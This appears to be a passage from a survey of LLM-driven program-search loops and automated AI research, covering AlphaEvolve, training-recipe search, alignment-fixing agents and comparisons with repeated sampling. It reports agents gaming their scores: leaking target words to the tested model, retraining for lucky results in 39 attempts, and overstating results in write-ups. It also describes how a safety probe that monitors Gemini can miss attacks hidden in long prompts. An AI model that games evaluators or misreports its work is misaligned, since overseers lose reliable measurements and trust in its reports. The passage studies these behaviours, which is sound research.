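These examples suggest the method is useful outside Google and outside computer science. But companies have no reason to include failures in a product announcement, and such announcements rarely show what the customer's engineers could have achieved with the same time and computing. The customers also had to design the scores. Coolblue's, for example, combined the first 7 days of the forecast with the full 28 and strictly penalized predicting too little demand, to avoid running out of stock.

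### Why these problems suited the method

Most of the successes are small improvements to code that runs constantly. A 0.7% gain in scheduling is valuable because it applies continuously to every machine Google has. The same gain in a program that runs once a week would hardly justify the effort of writing an evaluator.

The best results also came where scoring was fast. Where it was slow, as with multicore processors or optimizing programs with LLVM, progress stalled or people had to step in. Slow scoring also affects the choice of seed. In the discounted-machines task, Cheng and colleagues got better results from a simple seed than from the best published policy, because starting from the published policy limited what the search explored. Gupta and colleagues could not start from a simple seed because their simulations took too long.

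In nearly every case, the loop could change only a small, separate part of a large system. Schedulers, load balancers and cache policies make decisions that the rest of the system carries out. Cheng and colleagues do not expect current loops to do well on protocols that coordinate many machines, because a change in one place affects code in many others.

Finally, something other than the search had to guarantee that the code was correct. Borg, LLVM and the tiled kernel let the evolved rule choose only among valid options. This is the safest arrangement, since it doesn't depend on tests or on anyone understanding the new code. The attention code, the encryption code and the circuit lacked this protection, so people had to review the final versions. Expert review takes time and could become the bottleneck if loops produced many such changes.

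These conditions leave much of a research project to people. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, the two stages that a search loop automates. If a loop did both instantly, research would go at most 1.7 times as fast. Most of the remaining 58% or so of the time goes into choosing the problem, building the simulator or test system and writing up the results.

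## How far the loops reach into AI research

AlphaEvolve wrote a faster kernel for Gemini's training, which saved computing time but left the model itself unchanged. Automating AI research would mean improving what a model learns, finding out whether it is safe, and deciding which experiments are worth running.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided AI research into over sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A search loop needs a reliable score that takes little time or compute to produce, and few of these tasks have one.

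| Research step | Available score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a training recipe | Loss or accuracy after a fixed training time | The gain may vanish in a larger model |
| Designing an architecture | Benchmark results of a small model | Each score takes hours of GPU time |
| Cleaning training data | A language model's rating of cleaned samples | The rating may not predict how well a model learns from the data |
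| Designing a safety probe | False alarms and missed attacks | Results vary by chance between training runs |
| Correcting a known alignment failure | Public benchmarks for that failure | Benchmarks only approximate real use |
| Choosing a question | None | Experts disagree, and an answer may take months |
| Interpreting results | Review by people or by a model | Reviews are slow or unreliable |

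### Training recipes and architectures

The simplest loop of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. A coding agent edits a script that trains a small language model, runs it for a fixed time, such as five minutes on one GPU, and reads the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the loss fell and otherwise restores the old script, then records the result and starts again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because it is clear whether the loss fell, and because the time limit caps the compute a bad idea can use.

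According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Karpathy reduced the script to about 630 lines, and agents improved both the architecture and the settings over hundreds of unattended experiments. The setup has no islands and no population of programs. The agent chooses every experiment, while a person fixed the cycle and the rule for keeping an edit. That rule also keeps edits that scored well by luck.

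Other researchers have copied the pattern. The specialist agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improved all three of their starting recipes without human help during the search. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent evolves interpretability tools against two metrics. It keeps its memory in a spreadsheet file, and the surrounding code prompts it to continue if it stops early. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that combinations like these make it hard to separate the agent's contribution from that of the code around it.

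#### Ideas in plain language

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used a fixed loop in which the model proposes research ideas in words and other software turns them into experiments. The first task was to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a given quality as fast as possible, starting from the nanoGPT code. The second was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one question and rewards those that beat the group's average. Ideas could range from a new setting to a new algorithm.

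Each idea goes through three steps:

1. A model reads the idea and the baseline code and writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version does not fit the existing code, the model sees the error log and gets up to two chances to revise it.
2. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which waits for free GPUs.
3. A worker program runs the experiment and returns the score and the training logs.

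Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 84% of its own GRPO ideas into working experiments, while GPT-5 did so for only 42% of the same ideas. An idea's score therefore depends partly on which model codes it, and a good idea can look worthless if it is hard to program.

The outer loop runs for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, half of the prompts contain ideas that beat the baseline, with an instruction to combine their strengths. The other half contain a random sample of earlier ideas, with an instruction to propose something completely different. The share of combination prompts grows as the search proceeds.

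The best GRPO variant reached 69.4% accuracy on math problems, against 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The search and the students both optimized accuracy on the same problems used for scoring, so neither score is a held-out result. On nanoGPT, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while people competing on a public leaderboard had reached 2.1 minutes by December 2025. Some of their gains came from new methods, such as the Muon optimizer, which cut the record time by about a fifth in one step.

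Si and colleagues also tested two ways of using the scores, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, evolutionary search beat independent sampling with the same number of ideas from the second round on. For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the scores of its single proposals. Its average idea improved, but its best idea did not. The number of nanoGPT proposals that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. Failed experiments earned zero, and complicated ideas probably failed more often, so simple ideas were the safest to propose. The search used stronger models, so this was not an even comparison of search and training.

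A fixed loop determined the plan here, but people chose the tasks and had to keep the scores valid. During early development, the proposer models several times changed the code so that the language model being tested could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then introduced a fixed test that reveals one word at a time. They did not test whether the winning ideas work in larger models. Of the three proposers, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept benefiting from more rounds, while the other two leveled off early.

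#### Experiments that take hours

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) adds two stages to the usual cycle to get more out of each slow experiment. Before each proposal, the loop retrieves notes drawn from published research. After each experiment, a model reads the full logs and writes a short report for the database.

Their first task was to improve on DeltaNet, a language model design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. The loop ran for 1,773 rounds, testing candidates in models of about 20 million parameters and retraining the promising ones at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% across the accuracy benchmarks, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed model. Most of the gain over DeltaNet came from the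 benchmarks that had guided the search, where the new design was 1.52 points ahead, compared with only 0.25 points on six others.

The second task was cleaning training text. The real test of a cleaning strategy is to train a model on the result, but that costs far too much to do repeatedly, so the loop applied each strategy to 500 documents and had a language model rate 50 before-and-after pairs from 1 to 10. After the search, Xu and colleagues trained a model on the cleaned text. It averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the original text. Four benchmarks, two of them medical, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gain, and scores fell slightly on six.

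In the third task, the loop designed replacements for GRPO over 300 rounds. The best one raised accuracy on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 31.67%, a gain of three or four right answers. Gains on larger tests were smaller, such as from 82.0% to 85.6% on a set of 500 problems.

A fixed loop set the plan in all three tasks, though much of the direction came from human research. Xu and colleagues classified about half of the 1,773 architecture proposals as derived from the stored papers and 10.1% as novel. Of the 105 that beat DeltaNet, they classified 6.6% as novel.

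### Probes that monitor Gemini

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve on a safety problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of running Gemini, whereas a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model.

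The seed, a standard "attention probe," missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. It gives every token (a word or part of one) a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores, so a suspicious token counts for less as the prompt gets longer. If that token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, it carries 60% of the total weight among 100 ordinary tokens but only 0.15% among 100,000.

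The metric combined false alarms and missed attacks into one weighted error. The final version counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. AlphaEvolve ran early in the project, with a version of the metric that used somewhat different weights and left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and false alarms on long ordinary prompts.

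One run generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it closed about half the gap in test error between the seed and the best possible probe. They compared one program from early in the run and one from the end with their own designs.

| Probe | Overall test error | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
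|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Researchers' selected design | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Seed design trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

The final program matched the researchers' selected design to within chance and avoided the 22-fold increase in training cost that came with using long prompts. Both evolved programs take the highest score of any token so that ordinary text cannot dilute it, an idea the researchers had also found. But the final program did worse than the seed on both measures the metric left out.

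#### Gains that shrank on test data

The error fell more during the search than on the test data. One reason is that the same probe design gives different errors when trained from different random starting values, so a search that keeps the best of thousands of results selects lucky starts as well as good designs. Kramár and colleagues believe this caused a large early drop in error, and they reduced the problem by training each candidate several times.

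The programs also became stranger. The early program was the highest-score idea followed by one simple layer, while the final one had complicated gates and penalties. Late programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators." Kramár and colleagues blame one of their prompts, which asked for an idea that nobody else would think of and said to "make it crazy with a capital C."

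Each run followed a fixed loop, and people decided what to do between runs. They usually built a test environment, did a small run, checked measures that the search was not optimizing, worked out why those lagged, and then did a larger run, which tended to expose new computing bottlenecks. Surprises were common. For example, when they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts for testing the probes, it sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack.

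Kramár and colleagues recommend the method for safety problems where success can be scored with one or a few numbers. They advise starting with short runs, tracking extra measures throughout, and building an evaluator that can withstand intense optimization. Their research informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini, but the design they chose for further tests was one they had made themselves.

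### Correcting known alignment failures

Anthropic has gone further by automating the search for training methods that make models behave better. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks to guide the search and another that the agents never saw.

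Their score rewards progress on every benchmark at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed, and the score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 90%, 30% and none of it scores zero, even though its average is also 40%. The evaluator rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

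Five agents work on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, an agent reads a literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any score. A second model checks the code, and training then takes about half an hour on one GPU. Every iteration starts a fresh session, so the agent relies on a file of past attempts and scores. The agent therefore decides what to try, as a proposer does, while code controls the schedule, the budget and the test. *Athanor* (2026), a system for improving models after their initial training, divides the work similarly, with agents deciding the next step and separate services running the jobs and adding the results to a shared record.

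For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Searching on a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalized.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

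The check on general abilities was loose. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by training the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

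In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version of Opus 4.8 scored 65% on a set of behavioral audits, against 72% for the released version with Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusion to failures that people already know how to measure. The agents have no measure to optimize for rare or unfamiliar failures, which may be the dangerous ones.

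### Matching a human invention

A good score does not guarantee a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents controlled the research plan and spent thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

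GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same name (2026). The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Fable 5's score may understate what such a model can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about SDPO.

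These figures are compatible with the large gains over GRPO that Si et al. and Xu et al. found, because beating a standard method in a small experiment is easier than matching a new method that experts thought worth publishing.

### Questions without a score

Most research questions do not come with a benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data outside the expected distribution. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU time and full use of a computer and the web. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

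The agents held the plan throughout. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

- Poor judgment about what counts as publishable. The agents drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data.
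- Uncreative responses to problems. When reviews by other AI models exposed a weak design, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims. One author noticed the hypotheses becoming "narrower and less interesting."
- Failure to start over. The agent working on tabular data tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, settled on a negative result, and did not change course in the 110 hours that remained.
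- Poor use of resources. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Drift from instructions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

When the tabular question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent ran into nearly all of the same problems, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The study covered only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Even so, both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. Twelve colleagues surveyed beforehand gave a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so a stronger result would not have greatly surprised them.

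A fixed outer loop would avoid some of these failures. It can restart a stalled search on a schedule, as FunSearch does with its islands, spend its whole budget, and repeat the full instructions in every prompt. Kirgis and colleagues tried one such rule, a 48-hour wait before the agents could start writing, but they let a second model lift it early.

The problems of judgment and creativity are harder to fix with code, because the loop would need a score for unfinished research. AI models' reviews could supply one, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts found. But both papers were poor, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. The most lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A loop that selected papers by that tool's rating would have kept those drafts.

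Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, loops could greatly speed up AI development even if they never choose a research question. Other limits might then slow development. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests these could include computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments.

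## Whether the search code adds anything to repeated sampling

If the outer loop handles the long horizon of a project, the results should be worse without it. Researchers can test this by keeping the same model and evaluator but removing the program database, so that every request starts from the same prompt. This leaves independent sampling, in which the model writes many unconnected solutions and the researchers keep the best.

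Independent sampling is a strong baseline because the best result improves with more attempts, even if nothing learns from them. One roll of a die averages 3.5, the best of two rolls averages 4.47, and the best of twelve averages 5.88. Suppose a search loop adds one point to every roll, but each roll costs six times as much because the loop's prompts are longer. If both methods roll twice, the loop's best roll averages 5.47, compared with 4.47 for sampling. But the money for the loop's two rolls buys twelve ordinary ones, and the best of those averages 5.88. A fair test therefore has to give both methods the same budget, not the same number of attempts.

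The example leaves out the main purpose of a loop, which is to build on earlier results. A loop that added each roll to its previous best would soon pass 6, the most a single roll can give. This matters more for tasks that reward many improvements in a row than for tasks where a fresh attempt is almost as good.

### Removing the evolution

In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the FunSearch team tested four reduced versions of their system five times each on the combinatorial set with 3,003 members.

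| Version | Change | Runs that built the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | none | 2 of 5 |
| One example | prompts show one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | all programs evolve together | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt is the user's original one | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the model must write code that lists all candidates in order | 0 of 5 |

The team judged evolution and the skeleton to be the most important parts. With only five runs, the result for one island is weak by itself, since a method that succeeds 40% of the time fails five times in a row about 8% of the time. But the test helps settle whether unconnected samples would have done as well, which Davis's figures for FunSearch's best run left open. FunSearch's prompts contain only two short functions, so an evolved proposal probably took little more compute than an independent sample, and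 the comparison is roughly fair. The skeleton's importance also supports Davis, since a person wrote it.

Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. A version without evolution, which gave the model the same initial program every time, did worse on both problems. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when they removed the problem-specific context, used only a small model, stopped evolving the prompts, or let the model change only one part of the program. They ran each version three times and published curves without the underlying numbers, which makes the size of each effect hard to judge.

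*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives clearer figures, from a study of mobile networks. A network can divide its radio capacity into "slices," each with its own traffic and promised speed. The study had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide the capacity among slices as signal quality changes. Each method was run ten times, with 64 proposals per run. Independent sampling used the same prompt for all 64. Evolution used that prompt for the first 16, followed by 12 rounds of four edits to the best programs, and the model saw each program's score and a summary of its behavior.

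The researchers then tested the winners on 200 unseen simulations, using a scale on which a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a policy that always knows the current signal quality scores 100%. Sampling averaged 16.3% and evolution 32.1%. Sampling gained little after its first few programs, while evolution kept improving. The runs varied so much that the gap is only about twice its standard error. The choice of starting program made at least as large a difference. Evolution reached 51.0% when it started from the fixed rule, and 64.9% when it started from a rule they had written and tuned, which scored 58.9% alone.

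### Comparing at equal cost

The network study gave evolution and repeated sampling the same number of proposals. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison favors evolution. They replayed the logs of 600 runs of three search systems on five tasks, and drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. With GPT-5 mini as the proposer, an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens. A proposal in a search loop used 16,000 to 39,000, about six times as many on average, mainly because its prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones.

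The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's when both use the same number of tokens. The researchers excluded programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators. Each range covers the three search systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Copying data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
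| Ordering database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution clearly beat repeated sampling only on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps producing improvements there, while on the other four tasks a fresh sample is almost as good as an edit. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash complicate this explanation, because evolution's advantage on the same tasks was much larger.

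Small percentages can also matter. AlphaEvolve's circle packing beat the previous record by less than 0.1%, so a method that falls 4% short is far from a record. The comparison also favors sampling in two ways. First, it ends where the samples ran out, when evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving. Second, model providers usually charge less for reading a token than for writing one, and much of a search loop's extra cost comes from reading long prompts. Comparing the methods at equal token counts therefore probably overstates the loop's cost.

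*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods at equal cost instead. It gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, all using Gemini 2.5 models. One simple method was independent sampling. The other, called sequential conditioned sampling, asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

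Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Conditioned sampling did so on six, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. Conditioned sampling is itself a simple search loop, because the model sees earlier programs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against elaborate rules for choosing among programs than against building on earlier ones.

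The simple methods also did well in other areas. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, each limited to 24 hours, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, in six.

The kissing number in 11 dimensions was an exception. AlphaEvolve got 593, while ShinkaEvolve got 402 and both simple methods got 438. So $20 of sampling cannot replace every long search, but the gap does not measure how much AlphaEvolve's loop contributed, because AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

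Changing the problem's formulation often helped more than changing the search. On a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. People chose the new formulation, much as Ellenberg redirected FunSearch. Advice in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

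The design of a loop can still greatly affect its price. *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has a strong model propose strategies and a cheaper one write the code. It also arranges the prompts so that providers can reuse their processing of repeated text, which lowers the fee. With a limit of $1 per run on circle packing, it averaged 2.6354, compared with 2.50 to 2.62 for four other search systems, and its best run reached 2.63599 for $0.55. The paper did not test independent sampling, so its results don't show whether any of these search loops beats it.

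### How much of a long search is useful

A loop that carries a long horizon should keep benefiting from more rounds. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested this with the same three systems and five tasks. They ran every system 40 times on every task, for 200 rounds each time, and then worked out what a smaller budget would have achieved. Let v₁ to v₄₀ be the best scores of the 40 runs after a given number of rounds, from lowest to highest. The expected best score of *k* runs picked at random is

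Σ_j v_j · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction multiplying v_j is the chance that run *j* is the best of the *k*.

The best number of rounds per run varied widely. With a limit of 800 proposals on scheduling for language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Across the three computer-systems tasks, shorter runs did better than the longest possible ones in seven of the nine combinations of search system and task.

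Rankings also depended on the number of runs. On the task of copying data between clouds, EvoX was the worst of the three systems with one run each and the best with 40. Researchers usually run each system once, or at most three times, so many published rankings may be unreliable.

The chains of edits that lead to winning programs tend to be short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of the winning program in each of 121 runs of 100 rounds. The median winner was six edits away from the seed on mathematical problems and four on programming-contest problems. Most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the winner. AlphaEvolve's chain of 15 mutations for matrix multiplication is long by comparison.

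Some of the later edits made improvements that don't require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let an ordinary optimizer adjust their numerical constants, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, the search reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while adjusting an earlier program's constants gave 0.886. For problems like these, a short search for a good program structure followed by conventional tuning may work as well as a long search.

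In an extreme case, the script described in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $27.72 in model fees. The seed program, an ordinary optimizer, beat all ten old records before the first model call. The search loop then raised the total score on twelve problems from 59.39 to 59.98, so at least three-quarters of the gain over the old records came from the seed. Nearly all of the loop's gain came in its first five rounds, which cost $4.96, while the last nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. The records are real, but they mostly show that few people had tried hard to pack that many circles.

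### Keeping the best program

Keeping the best program so far and asking the model to edit it is the simplest part of the loop and has the strongest support. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests this rule almost in isolation. Hill Sampling samples 64 or 512 separate edits to the current best program from a frozen model, runs them all, and replaces the program if one scores at least as well. It has no islands or archive, and each prompt contains one program.

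The baseline used the same number of model calls to edit the original program repeatedly. Edits within a round have prompts of similar length, so the two methods use about the same compute per call. Hill Sampling was clearly better at packing 26 circles. In 14 rounds of 512 edits, which took under five hours on eight GPUs, it reached 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It was also the best method on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where it lowered the bound to 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Adding test-time training did not improve on it.

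On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, keeping the best program made no difference, and every method stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues blame the seed program, which looked only at whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain far larger ones. Editing the best program so far works poorly from such a starting point. A run with a different model, no seed program and a hint about the right kind of set reached 99%.

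In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) separated the effect of inheriting earlier work from the effect of seeing feedback on it. In 1,750 runs, a model tried to improve either a prompt for another model or a short program. In some runs the model edited the current best version each time, and in others it always edited the seed. They also varied how much the model saw of the cases where the version it was editing had failed.

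Inheriting the best version raised accuracy on unseen cases by 23.8 percentage points, averaged over seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. This was a larger gain than any improvement to the feedback produced. Runs that inherited the best version and saw only four raw mistakes were 15.7 points more accurate than runs that returned to the seed and saw a summary of all the mistakes, with correct answers. Using a larger model to write the proposals brought no clear gain.

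Yang and Shi point to three benefits of inheritance. Each new version keeps the rules from earlier ones, the list of mistakes covers the cases that remain unsolved, and the model can fix a few things at a time. Their tasks suited this approach because most of the seeds left out rules that the model could learn only from its mistakes. The searches ran for at most 12 evaluations, so they don't show how much inheritance would help in a longer project.

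### Showing feedback

Feedback is essential when it contains information that the prompt lacks. In one of Yang and Shi's tasks, a model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The basic loop reached 37.2% accuracy. Its early edits changed only the format of the answer and scored zero, so it kept returning to the seed prompt. Adding one sentence telling the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt raised accuracy to 85.6%. With that sentence but without inheritance, the model kept only the four categories it had seen in the first round, and accuracy was 31.7%.

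Thorough feedback seems to matter less in a loop that keeps its best version. In Yang and Shi's runs, a loop given summaries of all the mistakes scored 17.3 points higher in the second round than one given a list of the first four. The lead was gone by the fourth round, because the loop given the list had solved the first mistakes and others had taken their place on it.

The score alone may be enough feedback when the prompt already defines the problem completely. Beck and colleagues tried adding each program's output to the next prompt on the Erdős problem and found no benefit, but Gideoni and colleagues found that the machine learning competitions needed written feedback as well as scores. The network-slicing study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of inheriting a program, because its evolved proposals received a program and a report on it at the same time. In all of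 these systems, people decided in advance what feedback the model would see, whereas an agent that runs its own experiments between evaluations can look for what it needs.

### Maintaining variety

The evidence on variety is mixed. FunSearch with a single island built large sets but never the complete one. *CodeEvolve* tested its system with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, and found that MAP-Elites and the way islands exchange programs were both important for beating AlphaEvolve. When packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. When packing 26, a basic evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it. Showing the model two or three other good programs was enough to beat AlphaEvolve, but showing it only the program's own ancestors was not.

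Beck and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the Erdős problem. They tried editing several top programs instead of one, adding random or deliberately different programs, showing several programs in the same prompt, and evolving 64 separate groups. Each change made the results worse.

The difference may lie in how the searches use their model calls. Hill Sampling draws up to 512 edits of the same program at once, which produces much variety before selection, and it ran for no more than 80 rounds on the Erdős problem. FunSearch needed about two million programs to build its set, which gave near copies of an early success much more time to take over. The Erdős experiments also cover only one task, so they give a reason to try the simple method first but don't prove that islands are useless.

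Storing many different programs does not stop a search from repeating itself. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added by edits were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of 121 runs, and the pattern appeared in all four systems they studied, including ShinkaEvolve, despite its filter for near-duplicates. They suggest showing the model the lines deleted earlier in the lineage, which would be a simple addition to the program database.

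Running the search several times also adds variety without extra search code. Each run starts again from the seed, so it doesn't build on an earlier run's dead end. In comparisons by Oved and colleagues, many short runs often did better than a few long ones with the same total number of proposals, though nobody can yet predict the best split for a new task without trying several.

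## Whether one-shot proposals can match persistent agents

A one-shot proposer cannot run its code, find out where it goes wrong or try a fix before submitting. Since late 2025 many groups have removed this limit by putting an agent inside the loop or replacing the loop with one. These systems usually beat one-shot loops, but they add several abilities at once. An agent remembers earlier attempts, runs its own tests and often chooses which program to work on next. To find out which of these abilities matters, researchers have to remove one and keep the rest.

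### An agent with and without experiments

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) made such a comparison. The system keeps much of AlphaEvolve's structure, with three islands, a MAP-Elites archive and a regular exchange of good programs, but each island has its own persistent agent, which keeps a single conversation going for the whole search. The agent can edit the candidate program, submit it for scoring, and read any program that any island has submitted. Before each submission, it can also write and run up to ten scripts to test whatever it likes, but the scripts cannot access the evaluator or its data. When the conversation grows too long, the agent summarizes what failed, what it learned and what it plans to do, and continues from that summary.

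Peng and colleagues compared the full system with the same agent without the scripts, and with OpenEvolve, which generates each candidate from a single request. All three used the same task descriptions, seed programs and evaluators.

One task was online bin packing, with 120 items of sizes 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The score is the percentage by which a program's bin count exceeds a theoretical minimum. The other task was scheduling a workshop with ten machines. Jobs arrive at random, and whenever a machine becomes free, the program picks which waiting operation it does next. The score is the average lateness of the jobs divided by the lateness under a published rule. In both tasks the evaluator's test cases were hidden, but the task description explained how to generate similar ones.

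Peng and colleagues ran each method five times with each of three small, cheap models. The table shows the average final score, where lower is better.

| Task | Model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | DeepSeek | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
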